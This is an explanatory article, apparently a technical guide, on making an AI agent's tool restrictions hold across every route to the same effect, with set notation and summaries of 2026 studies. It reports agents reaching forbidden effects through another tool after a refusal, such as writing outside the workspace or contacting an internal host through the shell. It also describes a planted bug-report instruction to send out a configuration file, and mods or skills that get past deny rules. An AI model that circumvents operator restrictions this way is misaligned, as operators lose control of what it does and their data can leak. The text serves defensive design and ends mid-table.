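# Enforcing an AI agent's tool restrictions on every route to the same action

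## What a tool restriction is and what it should stop

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, open web pages or call other services. A tool restriction is a limit that an operator, the person or organisation that sets up the agent, places on what the agent may do with those tools. The operator may want the agent to leave certain files alone, spend no money, or contact only a few machines on the internet. Agent software commonly lets the operator write such limits as rules about single tools. But the operator usually wants to limit an action, and an agent with several tools can often perform the same action in several ways.

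### How a tool call runs

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between an application and the model. The application specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take. The model chooses when to call them and with what arguments, but it never runs anything itself. The program around the model, called the harness, offers it tools, checks its calls and runs them.

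1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named tool with given arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* adds that each call carries an identifier, which later ties the result to the request.
3. The harness compares the call with the operator's rules, then runs it, asks a person, or refuses.
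4. The harness puts the result or the refusal into the conversation, and the model continues from there.

OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out much the same cycle in five steps, again with the code running on the application's side.

A rule can stop a call only at step 3, and some tools skip that step. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a web search that Anthropic runs on its own servers, returning the results in the same response as the model's answer. The operator can choose not to offer such a tool, but the operator's harness can't inspect each search before it happens.

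### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three kinds of rule. Here is one of each, in its own notation, where WebFetch is the tool that retrieves web pages, Bash the tool that runs shell commands, and Read the tool that opens files:

```
allow   WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)
ask     Bash(git push *)
deny    Read(./.env)
```

The allow rule lets the agent fetch pages from one host without anyone's approval. The ask rule makes the harness stop and prompt the user before the agent publishes its code changes. The deny rule blocks the agent's file tools from reading a file that often holds passwords. All three are per-tool rules, which name a tool and sometimes add a pattern for its arguments. The deny rule names only the Read tool, but Anthropic says it also blocks the Edit and Write tools on the same path and covers file commands that Claude Code recognises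 in the shell, such as cat and head. Claude Code also tries to apply it to the search tools Grep and Glob. The rule does not cover a script that opens the file itself.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A more specific rule gets no priority, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a broader deny rule. If the operator denies a tool by its bare name, Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context. If the operator denies only certain arguments, the tool stays in context and the harness blocks matching calls when the model makes them.

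An operator could instead write the restriction into the prompt, or into the file of standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Anthropic says that such instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. The model can overlook an instruction, misread it or follow some other text instead. A harness rule is ordinary program code and produces the same result however the model arrived at the call. One advantage of an instruction is that "Contact only these two hosts" covers every tool the agent has, whereas a rule written for one tool covers that tool and at most the few others to which the harness extends it.

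### A coding agent with two approved hosts

Suppose a coding agent works on a software project with seven tools.

| Tool | What it does | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| web_fetch | Retrieves the page at a given URL | In the harness |
| read_file | Reads a file | In the harness |
| write_file | Creates or changes a file | In the harness |
| shell | Runs any command, including the project's tests and the package installer | In separate processes on the operator's machine |
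| browser | Opens pages, fills in forms and runs the scripts on them | In a browser on the operator's machine |
| issue_tracker | Reads and updates bug reports, and can fetch an attachment from a URL | On a remote server |
| spawn_agent | Starts a subagent, a further agent with tools of its own | In a new session |

The agent uses the issue tracker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to an agent. The shell and the browser are general-purpose tools that run whatever the agent gives them, so they can produce many different results.

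The operator wants the agent to send HTTP requests only to a documentation site (docs.example.com) and a package index (packages.example.com), from which it installs the libraries the project needs. Programs use HTTP requests to get pages from web servers or send them data. A request to an unknown server can leak source code or passwords, and the reply can contain text or software that nobody has vetted. So the operator denies web_fetch for all other hosts.

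In Claude Code, a deny rule on the whole fetching tool would override the two allow rules and block the approved hosts too. The operator has to allow the two hosts and have the harness refuse calls that match neither rule, for example by running the session in a mode that refuses any call that would otherwise prompt the user. This creates an allowlist, which permits only what the operator lists. A denylist, which permits everything the operator doesn't list, would have to include every unwanted host on the internet, and nobody could list them all.

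If the operator sets the restriction correctly, a web_fetch call to any third host fails, and the other six tools work as before. Anthropic warns that restricting WebFetch does not prevent network access if the agent can still use Bash. Files have the same problem. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help page for the university's own users, explains that files on a computer can be reached through the built-in file tools or through shell commands, and warns that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

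### Consistent enforcement and its two failures

The operator wants to prevent an effect, meaning what a call changes or discloses in the world, but the rule covers only one route to it. Here the effect is sending an HTTP request, and the resource it acts on is a host. A route is a call or chain of calls by which the agent can bring about the effect. Enforcement is consistent when the system refuses a forbidden effect whichever route the agent tries, and still allows permitted effects.

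A tool restriction can fail either by leaving a route open or by mistakenly blocking a legitimate one. For example, the harness may refuse a web_fetch call to an unapproved host while the same request goes out through the browser. An operator who discovers this might cut off all network access for everything except web_fetch. The agent could then still read about a library, but the package installer, which runs in the shell, could no longer download it from a host that the operator approved.

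Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, state the requirement as a set inclusion. In simplified notation, let P be the effects that the approved policy permits and E the effects that the controls actually in place allow. The controls preserve the policy if

α(E) ⊆ P

where α translates concrete calls into the terms of the policy. The translation matters because a shell command and a web_fetch call look nothing alike as calls, and the system has to recognise both as a request to a given host. An open route is an element of α(E) that lies outside P. The inclusion runs in one direction only, so a system that refuses everything satisfies it perfectly; Zhou and Zhang treat blocked work as a cost to usefulness and not as a breach of the policy. For someone who has to build a restriction, that cost deserves equal attention, since people who cannot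 do their work tend to loosen the rules or switch them off.

The failures also differ in how soon anyone notices them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, recommends basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block legitimate access, which users notice quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes access tends to allow something it should block, which normal use may never reveal. In the example, a broken package installation shows up the first time the agent needs a library, but an open route through the browser can go unnoticed for months.

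### Older ideas behind the definition

Computer security has dealt with alternate routes for over fifty years. Saltzer and Schroeder called their central principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the check has to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also said designers should be sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Agent harnesses reuse earlier results in this way when they offer a "don't ask again" button.

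The same paper explains why the principle is hard to satisfy. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so to prove that a system meets it, the designer has to show that the system counters every possible threat. Showing that web_fetch refuses a bad host is far from enough.

Three years earlier, a panel working for the US Air Force had put the idea in a more mechanical form. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who could write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user may do. A mechanism that implements a reference monitor has to meet three requirements.

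- **It must be tamper-proof.** Whoever can alter the mechanism can void its decisions. In the running example, a write_file tool that can change the harness's settings could rewrite the rules that bind the agent.
- **The system must always invoke it.** If some programs run without the check, then those programs belong to the security apparatus themselves and have to meet the same standard.
- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases and that nothing goes around it.

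Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program called on the operating system to perform input and output on the user's behalf, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state that suspended the confinement, so the system did not always invoke the check. The entire operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. Similarly, the issue tracker's server in the running example fetches attachments on the agent's behalf, and a rule on web_fetch does not apply to that fetch.

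Anderson also thought that a system that only let users run queries could meet the standard on existing equipment, but one that offered general programming could not. An agent with only web_fetch and read_file resembles the query system. Once the operator adds a shell, the agent can run arbitrary programs, and checks on named tools are no longer enough. This is why there is interest in controls that act on running code, such as a sandbox, which the operating system enforces on a process and its children.

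MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of recurring flaws in software and hardware that includes standard names for these problems. MITRE's *CWE-424*, improper protection of alternate path, applies when a product fails to protect every path by which a user can reach a restricted function or resource. MITRE's example is a document-sharing tool that hid certain directories from its listings but still served their files to anyone who requested them directly. The open browser in the running example is another case. CWE-424 belongs to a broader class, *CWE-638*, not using complete mediation, in which a product does not check access every time something uses a resource. The broader class also covers access that continues after permission is withdrawn, as when a subagent can still reach a host after the operator has removed that host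 from the list, even though this involves no alternate path. For CWE-638, MITRE advises developers to identify every code path that might reach the sensitive resource and, if they can, to send all of them through a single interface that performs the check.

### Why an agent takes another route

Agents often get around a restriction through ordinary problem solving, treating a refusal as information about how to reach their goal. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents choose their own path while they work, and that permission for one path need not cover another. An agent whose request times out may change the arguments, split the request or switch tools. They argue this from the way agents operate and do not measure how often it happens. In Claude Code, when a user answers a permission prompt with No and adds a comment, the harness passes the comment to the model as the reason and the model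 continues working, whereas a bare No in the main conversation ends the turn. Users generally want the agent to carry on, for example by reading the official documentation when it cannot reach a blog post, but the same persistence may lead it to try fetching the post through the shell.

The agent may also misunderstand what the operator forbade, because the model sees the refusal but may never see the policy behind it. Some of Claude Code's refusal messages state that the agent lacks permission to use a particular tool. From such a message about web_fetch, a model could reasonably infer that the tool is off limits but the request itself is fine. If the operator has denied the tool outright, it is missing from the model's context, so the model has no refusal to interpret, only a page to fetch and six tools, including a shell.

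Another threat is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent will read. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace the problem to a failure to separate instructions from the material the agent is supposed to process. In the running example, a stranger could file a bug report with a line telling the agent to send a configuration file to an outside address. When the agent reads the report through issue_tracker, that line enters the same conversation as the operator's instructions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish influence from authority, so that a document can supply facts for a decision without having the authority to approve a new recipient. The model may still follow the planted instruction. An attacker, unlike a merely persistent agent, also has a reason to look for routes the operator overlooked.

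How much a weak restriction helps depends on the cause. A clearer prompt or a more informative refusal can correct a mistaken agent and steer a persistent one, but it is less effective against injected text, which can contradict it in the same conversation. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguished features that prevent mistakes from features that protect, and warned against claiming any security for a system that has only the first kind. Anthropic's shell rules are of the first kind by its own description, since a deny or ask rule for a command covers the form in which the model usually writes it and is not a security boundary around the program.

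## Why blocking one tool can leave the action possible

A per-tool rule covers only some of the routes to an effect, so an operator who wants to prevent the effect has to judge all the rules together. Set notation shows what the rules have to achieve.

### The set of routes to an effect

Let e be an effect that the operator wants to prevent, and let R(e) be the set of all routes by which the agent can cause it. In the running example, e is an HTTP request to an unapproved host. R(e) includes calling web_fetch, running a program in the shell, opening a page in the browser, having the issue tracker fetch an attachment, and starting a subagent that does one of these things. It also includes combinations of tools, such as using write_file to add code to the project's tests and then running the tests in the shell.

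A rule removes a route if it refuses at least one call that the route needs. Write B(r) for the routes that rule r removes. With rules r₁ to rₙ in place, the operator has prevented e only if

R(e) ⊆ B(r₁) ∪ B(r₂) ∪ … ∪ B(rₙ)

To prevent an action, the rules must together block every route to it. The rule on web_fetch blocks the direct call and any chain that depends on it, but the agent can still send the request through the shell, the browser or the issue tracker. Even one remaining route violates Zhou and Zhang's condition for preserving a policy.

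If an operator blocks five of the six routes to an action, the agent can still use the sixth. The agent may take the action less often, but an attacker who controls what it reads can use that route too. A chain of calls, however, breaks when any one of its calls fails. A rule that denies the shell therefore also stops the agent from using write_file to add code to the tests and then running it, so the operator doesn't have to block write_file.

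A permitted effect, by contrast, needs at least one route to stay open. Suppose f is the download of a library from packages.example.com. The package installer runs in the shell, so denying the shell blocks the only route in R(f), along with several routes to e. To block those routes to e and still allow f, a rule would have to distinguish the two kinds of shell call, which is hard because the text of a command doesn't reliably show what the command will do. When one tool can produce both a forbidden and a permitted effect, a rule that allows or denies the whole tool gets one of them wrong.

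### Why a general-purpose tool undoes an allowlist

The read_file tool can only disclose what a file contains, whereas the shell can start any program the agent names. A developer's machine usually has network clients, code interpreters, database clients and version-control tools, and if the right program is missing, the agent can often write it. The shell can therefore do almost everything that the operator's user account may do on that machine, which makes it a route to almost any effect. A browser has a similar reach on the web, where it can act on any site the user has logged in to.

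Suppose the operator replaces the single deny rule with an allowlist of tools, A. The agent can still produce at least the union of F(t) over all the tools in A, and possibly more by combining them. If A holds only read_file and shell, the operator has cut seven tools to two, yet the agent can still write files and contact any host, because the shell does both. The agent loses the effects that depend on something the shell can't reach, such as editing a bug report when only the harness has the password for the issue tracker. An allowlist that includes one general-purpose tool lets the agent do nearly as much as it could with no list, so the number of permitted tools is a poor measure of what the agent can do.

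### Measuring outcomes instead of tools

The preprint *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode. Each agent has several modes with different permissions, and the study covers 13 such configurations. For each one, it examines what the agent can do with any of its tools and who has to take part.

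The study starts from a fixed list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials. They cover files, running programs, networks and services, user accounts, software delivery, databases and business applications. Each outcome has a contract that specifies the starting state and the test for success. For instance, a deployment counts only if the running application changes, not just the code repository. Because the contract doesn't specify which tool to use, the same outcome can be used to compare agents with very different tools.

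Chen and colleagues look for minimal sufficient coalitions, groups of parties that can bring about an outcome but could not if any member were removed. The possible parties are the assistant that runs the tools, the user who approves requests, and, in some configurations, a second language model that reviews them. Suppose one route to deleting a file needs the user's approval and another doesn't. The assistant can then delete the file alone, so the user's approval isn't required. An ask rule therefore makes a person's approval necessary only if it covers every route to the action, just as a deny rule must cover every route to block it.

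Two measures describe a configuration. System Authority, v, is the share of the 599 outcomes that some coalition can bring about:

v = (number of reachable outcomes) / 599

Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest coalition that can bring about each reachable outcome. A value of 1 means that each reachable outcome needs only one party. System Authority includes outcomes that need a reviewer's consent, so a high v does not by itself mean the agent can act unsupervised.

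A third measure, Principal Authority, is a single party's average score over all 599 outcomes. The party scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if the smallest coalition that needs it has two members, 1/3 if it has three, and 0 if the party can't contribute.

To fill in these numbers, Chen and colleagues read the source code of one fixed version of each agent and worked out which tools each mode offers, what those tools can reach and when they need approval. They ran the operations in controlled environments with synthetic data, and supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves. They recorded a working route to each reachable outcome, with an argument that no smaller coalition could reach it, and what blocked each route to the unreachable outcomes.

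| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | Need one party | Need two | Need three | Average parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
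| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.67 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.95 |

OpenCode's Plan mode is meant for planning a change before making it, so it denies the main agent ordinary use of the built-in editing tool. But the agent still has an unsandboxed shell and can hand work to a subagent that is allowed to edit files. It can therefore produce the same 537 listed outcomes in Plan as in Build, the mode for making changes, all without anyone's approval. In Plan, the agent has another way to produce every listed outcome that the editing tool could produce in Build.

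Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell and can reach 76 outcomes, 86% fewer than the 552 the other modes can reach. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing shell. The agent can still read files through its built-in tools, but it cannot delete anything on the list. An operator comparing OpenCode and Gemini CLI by mode name would expect the two Plan modes to behave alike.

Codex's modes allow almost the same outcomes and differ mainly in who has to agree to them. In Ask mode the user reviews certain requests, and in Auto mode a reviewing model called Guardian does. Full Access adds only two outcomes to the 597 possible in the other modes, but it removes the reviewer from 279. The assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone in Ask mode and all 599 in Full Access, and its Principal Authority rises from 0.764 to 1.

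Gemini CLI's optional model review, by contrast, leaves the set of reachable outcomes unchanged but adds a reviewing model to nearly all the routes. In Yolo mode, which runs ordinary shell commands without asking the user, turning the review on reduces the number of outcomes the assistant can bring about alone from 545 to 11. Those 11 finish before the call reaches the reviewer. The review covers so many outcomes because almost all calls pass through the step where it runs, whichever tool they use.

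Restricting one kind of resource, like restricting one tool, can leave an agent able to act through others. Codex's Guardian runs under a profile labelled read-only, yet Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes it could bring about by itself. Most were reads, but 29 were not, including changes to shells that were already running and the reversal of a pending database transaction. The profile limited Guardian's file writes but left other resources open. Chen and colleagues also found ways past some of the command checks in Codex and OpenCode, though these had less effect where a sandbox still limited the command once it ran.

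The results apply to the versions and settings tested, and vendors change both. The study weights every outcome equally, so clearing a terminal window counts as much as deploying an application. That affects the 86% figure for Gemini CLI but not the comparison of OpenCode's two modes, which match outcome by outcome. Chen and colleagues also note that they may have missed routes, so the number of reachable outcomes is a lower bound and the number of parties needed is an upper bound. In Codex, they found that eight outcomes that first appeared to need a reviewer had a route without one. The study shows what an agent could do but did not measure how often a model would do it.

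### One tool refuses and another complies

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what models do in experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Their paper, *Ring-0 by Default*, is named after the processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs without restriction. They argue that coding agents have taken over many functions of an operating system but few of its protections.

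Two of its thirteen experiments concern alternate routes. Each run used a fresh container with no internet connection. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the model gpt-6.1-sol made the decisions, with five runs for each combination of agent and settings. Li and colleagues judged the results by inspecting the container afterwards rather than relying on what the tools reported.

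The first experiment tested writing a file outside the workspace, the folder where the agent is supposed to work. In bypass mode, the most permissive of the three modes tested, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused the write. A shell command wrote to the same place under all three agents. When the real model ran Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

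The second experiment is closer to the running example because it involved reaching a host on an internal network. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the host, but a shell command reached it under all three agents. With the real model, Codex CLI reached the host in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one. Codex CLI has no fetching tool, so the model went straight to the shell. Under Claude Code the model never tried, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's choice, not to a barrier in the harness. They suspect that the agents' different system prompts and tool descriptions explain the different results, but they did not test this.

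These are small experiments with one model and one version of each product. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The file result applies to all three agents only in bypass mode, because in the stricter modes Codex CLI uses a sandbox and Claude Code asks for approval. Still, Zhou and Zhang argued from the way agents operate that a model refused by one tool may finish the job with another, with no attacker involved, and the four runs in which a refusal preceded the shell command are direct evidence for this.

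### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) used 544 simulated tasks to test whether an agent with both narrow and broad tools normally keeps to the narrow ones. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it alone, but three carry more authority than the task needs. In one task, the agent has to raise a limit for a service in a test environment. It can use a tool confined to that environment or an administrator's override that skips the usual validation.

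The first call to each weaker tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service under maintenance, and the second succeeds. The stronger tools always work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and the study counts a task as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool while it has yet to try one of the weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

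Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on the same tasks with and without tool failures. When no tool failed, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of tasks. When the weaker tools failed at first, it switched to a stronger one too early in 56.6%. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%.

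Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably lower the over-privileged rate. Yang and colleagues tried one such method on two models, and the rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Instructing models to use the least authority needed for the job also lowered the rate, but by less once the weaker tools had failed.

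Parkinson and colleagues compared that instruction with labels giving each tool's privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest effect among the hosted models, and its results distinguish between using a stronger tool too early and using one at all.

| What the model received | Stronger tool used too early | Stronger tool used at any point | Task completed without a stronger tool |
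|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model usually tried each weaker tool once and then used a stronger one, although a second attempt at any weaker tool would have worked. Even with both aids, it used a stronger tool in about two out of five tasks. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but cannot replace it.

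The two studies show that many models respond to an obstacle by turning to a broader tool. In a coding agent that tool is usually the shell, and to the model a refused web_fetch call is another obstacle. Neither study shows how often agents work around a rule, because the failures were temporary faults rather than denials and the agents were free to use every tool. The models tested are also not the newest, and Parkinson and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels.

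### When a per-tool rule is enough

A per-tool rule can be useful even if the agent could still get the same effect another way. Most models start with the narrow tool. When Parkinson and colleagues tested eight models without labels or instructions, each made its first call to a stronger tool in at most 12.9% of tasks. A rule on web_fetch is therefore likely to catch an ordinary mistake at the first attempt, and some models then give up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failure.

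Per-tool rules also reduce how often the agent interrupts the user. Gemini CLI's Auto-edit mode requires confirmation for 382 outcomes, compared with 473 in Default mode, while the set of reachable outcomes stays the same. Having fewer prompts matters for safety as well as comfort. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that people accept most of the prompts they see, and a user who has to approve every page from the documentation site is unlikely to read the one prompt that deserves attention.

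An operator may place too much trust in a rule that blocks only some routes to an action. Li and colleagues regard a check that can be bypassed through another path as more dangerous than no check, because the system appears protected. A partial rule can also shift the action to a route that is harder to monitor. For example, the harness can read the address in a web_fetch call, but if a test suite contacts the same host, the harness's log may contain only the command that started the tests.

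A per-tool rule is enough to prevent an effect when it covers all of R(e). That can happen if the agent has no general-purpose tool, or if the resource is reachable only through the restricted tool. Suppose the operator wants to stop the agent from closing bug reports. If only the issue tracker's server can act on the tracker, and neither the browser nor the shell has a login for it, denying the server's close operation removes every route. The operator has to verify those conditions, and they stop holding if someone later logs in to the tracker through the agent's browser.

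The rule is also enough when another control, such as a sandbox that limits network access, already covers the remaining routes. The rule then gives the agent an earlier and clearer refusal. It may also be enough when the operator only wants a mistake to happen less often and can easily undo it, for example when the rule is meant to keep the agent from spending time on irrelevant web pages.

The two-host restriction, as the operator has set it up, meets none of these conditions. The agent has a shell and a browser, nothing else limits their network access, and the agent reads bug reports that strangers can write. It also works with source code, and the operator cannot undo the disclosure if a request sends that code to an unknown server.

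## Stating the restriction and listing every route to it

The operator has to find the remaining routes before closing them. This means restating the restriction without naming a tool, listing everything that can act for the agent, recording what each item can do, and working out what the items can do together. The operator then runs harmless trials to see which suspected routes work.

### From a tool to an effect on a resource

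The restated rule needs to specify the effect it prohibits, the resources it applies to and any exceptions. For the coding agent, it might read: "The agent must not cause an HTTP request to any host except docs.example.com and packages.example.com." "Cause" is better than "send" because it also covers requests that another program makes on the agent's behalf.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system for authorising MCP calls. Its rules apply whichever tool makes the call. One file-search tool may be able to open any path on a machine, so you can tell little from its name about what a call will touch. ConLeash sorts resources into a few location classes, such as the local machine and the external network. A rule specifies where data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and which effects are involved, such as reading or writing.

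Small changes in wording change which tools the operator has to worry about.

| Wording | What it forbids | Tools that can lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| "No web_fetch" | Calls to one tool | web_fetch, and spawn_agent if a subagent has web_fetch |
| "No HTTP request to other hosts" | Web requests to all but two hosts, from any program | All except read_file |
| "No outbound traffic" | Any contact with another computer | All seven |

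The read_file tool appears only in the last row because some file paths lead to another computer. Anthropic warns that just looking up such a path can contact the host it names and, on Windows, send that host the user's credentials. This happens without an HTTP request. Recent versions of Claude Code therefore prompt the user before reading from a network path, even if an allow rule covers the whole Read tool. The most permissive mode skips this prompt.

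An operator who mainly fears leaks may prefer the broadest wording, since version-control programs can also send source code to another machine without HTTP. Taken literally, though, "no outbound traffic" blocks the two approved hosts. If the model runs on its vendor's servers, it also stops the agent, because the harness has to send the conversation there at every step. The HTTP wording has a similar problem, because the harness contacts the model's vendor and the issue tracker's server, and neither is on the approved list. The operator should list both connections as exceptions and limit them to the harness's own traffic. The issue tracker exception then doesn't cover a request that the tracker's server makes to another address the agent gave it.

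A rule can also be too broad because it identifies an effect by the code that produces it. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) mapped what each part of a trading application, including its AI features, is allowed to do. The first draft of the map prohibited the AI from changing settings, and it treated any use of the function that writes data files as a change of settings. Four of the application's five entry points failed the check because the AI writes its own activity log with the same function. Takashita had to distinguish the files by name to make the rule match its purpose.

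### When two tools are equivalent

Whether two tools "do the same thing" depends on which effect the operator wants to restrict. The HTTP restriction concerns only which hosts a call contacts, so a web_fetch call and a shell command that contact the same host are equivalent, even if one returns text to the model and the other saves a file. If the operator instead wanted to stop the agent from submitting web forms, the restriction would have to cover the browser and the shell but not web_fetch, which only retrieves pages.

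Let π(c) be the part of call c's outcome that the restriction refers to. Calls a and b are equivalent relative to that restriction if π(a) = π(b). For a payment, π includes more fields than for a web request. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) lists payer, payee, currency, amount and source of funds among the relevant fields. An agent might request the same payment through a direct service call, generated code, a shell command or a browser, and all four should produce the same values for these fields. Conversely, calling the same function name can have a different effect after a service changes.

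Nobody can compute π reliably for arbitrary programs, so the same paper instead puts a trusted adapter in front of each protected operation. The adapter describes the operation's effect in a fixed set of fields. The design either refuses general code or confines it to a cautious upper limit on its effects. An operator can use that upper limit in an inventory. The entry for the shell should list everything a program could do with the shell's access, rather than the commands the agent usually runs.

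### What belongs in the inventory

The inventory should cover everything the agent's actions can trigger, including anything missing from the model's list of tools. The built-in tools are the easiest to list, but one capability may have several names. In Cowork, a mode of Anthropic's desktop application, Claude runs shell commands through a separate MCP tool instead of the Bash tool. Anthropic says that a deny rule on the whole Bash tool also applies to this MCP tool, but an allow rule does not.

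Some harnesses also load tools only when the model searches for them. Takashita had a commercial coding agent list its tools during one session and found 143. Only 43 were visible at the start, so an operator who copied the opening list would have missed the 100 that appeared only after a search.

For each MCP server, the operator should record where it runs, which accounts it can use and which hosts it can contact. Two servers may offer tools with almost identical descriptions even though one works only on local files and the other sends its input to an outside company.

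Extensions to the harness belong on the list too. In Claude Code, a hook is a command that the harness runs at a set moment, such as before each tool call, so an agent that can edit a hook can use it to run code. Another kind of extension, a mod, can answer permission checks. Anthropic says that on a machine without centrally managed settings or an organisation's login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes similar failures involving skills, which are packaged instructions that may come with a list of permitted tools. In one, a skill's permitted tools get past a deny rule. In another, which the paper marks as believed rather than tested, a second agent program running inside the harness uses its own shell to put itself in a more permissive mode.

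A subagent needs its own entry in the list because its tools and rules may differ from its parent's. *Metis* (2026), a paper on a control layer for software agents, tested a subagent with and without two protections, a permission check and a tool list limited by the plan. With both in place, the system blocked a forbidden effect and the subagent saw none of the five tools that could have produced it. With both removed, the effect occurred and the subagent saw all five tools. The test used one case per condition and removed both protections together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

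The easiest routes to forget are through trusted programs that later run or load what the agent writes, such as test runners, build systems, editors that load project settings, and services that test uploaded code. Git, the version-control program, can run scripts stored in a project folder, known as git hooks, so Claude Code prompts for approval when a command moves to a different folder and then runs git, even if neither part would need approval on its own. The operator should check which programs read from each place the agent can write.

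### Recording what each item can do

For each item, the operator records what it needs before it can act, which resources it reads, and which it changes or contacts. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses a compact format that gives each tool an effect type and two footprints, which are patterns that identify the resources it reads and writes. A calendar tool that updates an event reads and writes that one event, while a tool that searches the calendar reads every event. An argument whose value isn't known in advance becomes a wildcard, which matches anything. In the running example, web_fetch contacts whichever host appears in its URL, and the shell's footprint is a wildcard for both files and hosts.

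A tool's description is weak evidence for these entries because it may omit a service that the tool contacts in the background. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that compares a tool's description with its behaviour at runtime and records mismatches such as undeclared network communication. A separate policy then decides whether to reject the tool, restrict it or only warn. Zhou and Zhang recommend combining several kinds of evidence. Program analysis can identify operations a tool might perform, execution records show what it did, and developers can explain what happens inside a service that outsiders can't inspect. For such a service, they also suggest doing trial runs in a sandbox, tracking the data that leaves, and marking any effect that remains uncertain.

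The operator should treat an uncertain effect as possible until they learn otherwise. If they don't know whether the issue tracker's server will fetch from any address or only from the tracker's own storage, they should list it in the inventory as able to contact any host. If that entry is wrong, the result is one unnecessary trial, but wrongly assuming that the server can reach only its own storage would leave a route off the list.

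### Computing what the agent can reach

With the records in place, the operator can calculate which effects the agent can produce by combining items. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) gives a suitable rule, although it uses the rule for a different purpose, to show a model only the tools it needs for its next step. Let s be the set of conditions that already hold, Rᵢ the conditions that item i needs, and Eᵢ the conditions it produces. Then

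s → s ∪ Eᵢ  if Rᵢ ⊆ s

If everything an item needs is already available, the rule adds what the item produces. To find everything the agent could bring about, the operator applies the rule to all the items at once and repeats until a round adds nothing. The process has to stop, because each round before the last adds at least one condition from a finite list.

Suppose the operator denies web_fetch, shell, browser, issue_tracker and spawn_agent, leaving the agent with only read_file and write_file. The developer also has a test runner that reruns the project's tests whenever a file changes.

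| Round | New condition | Item that produces it |
|---|---|---|
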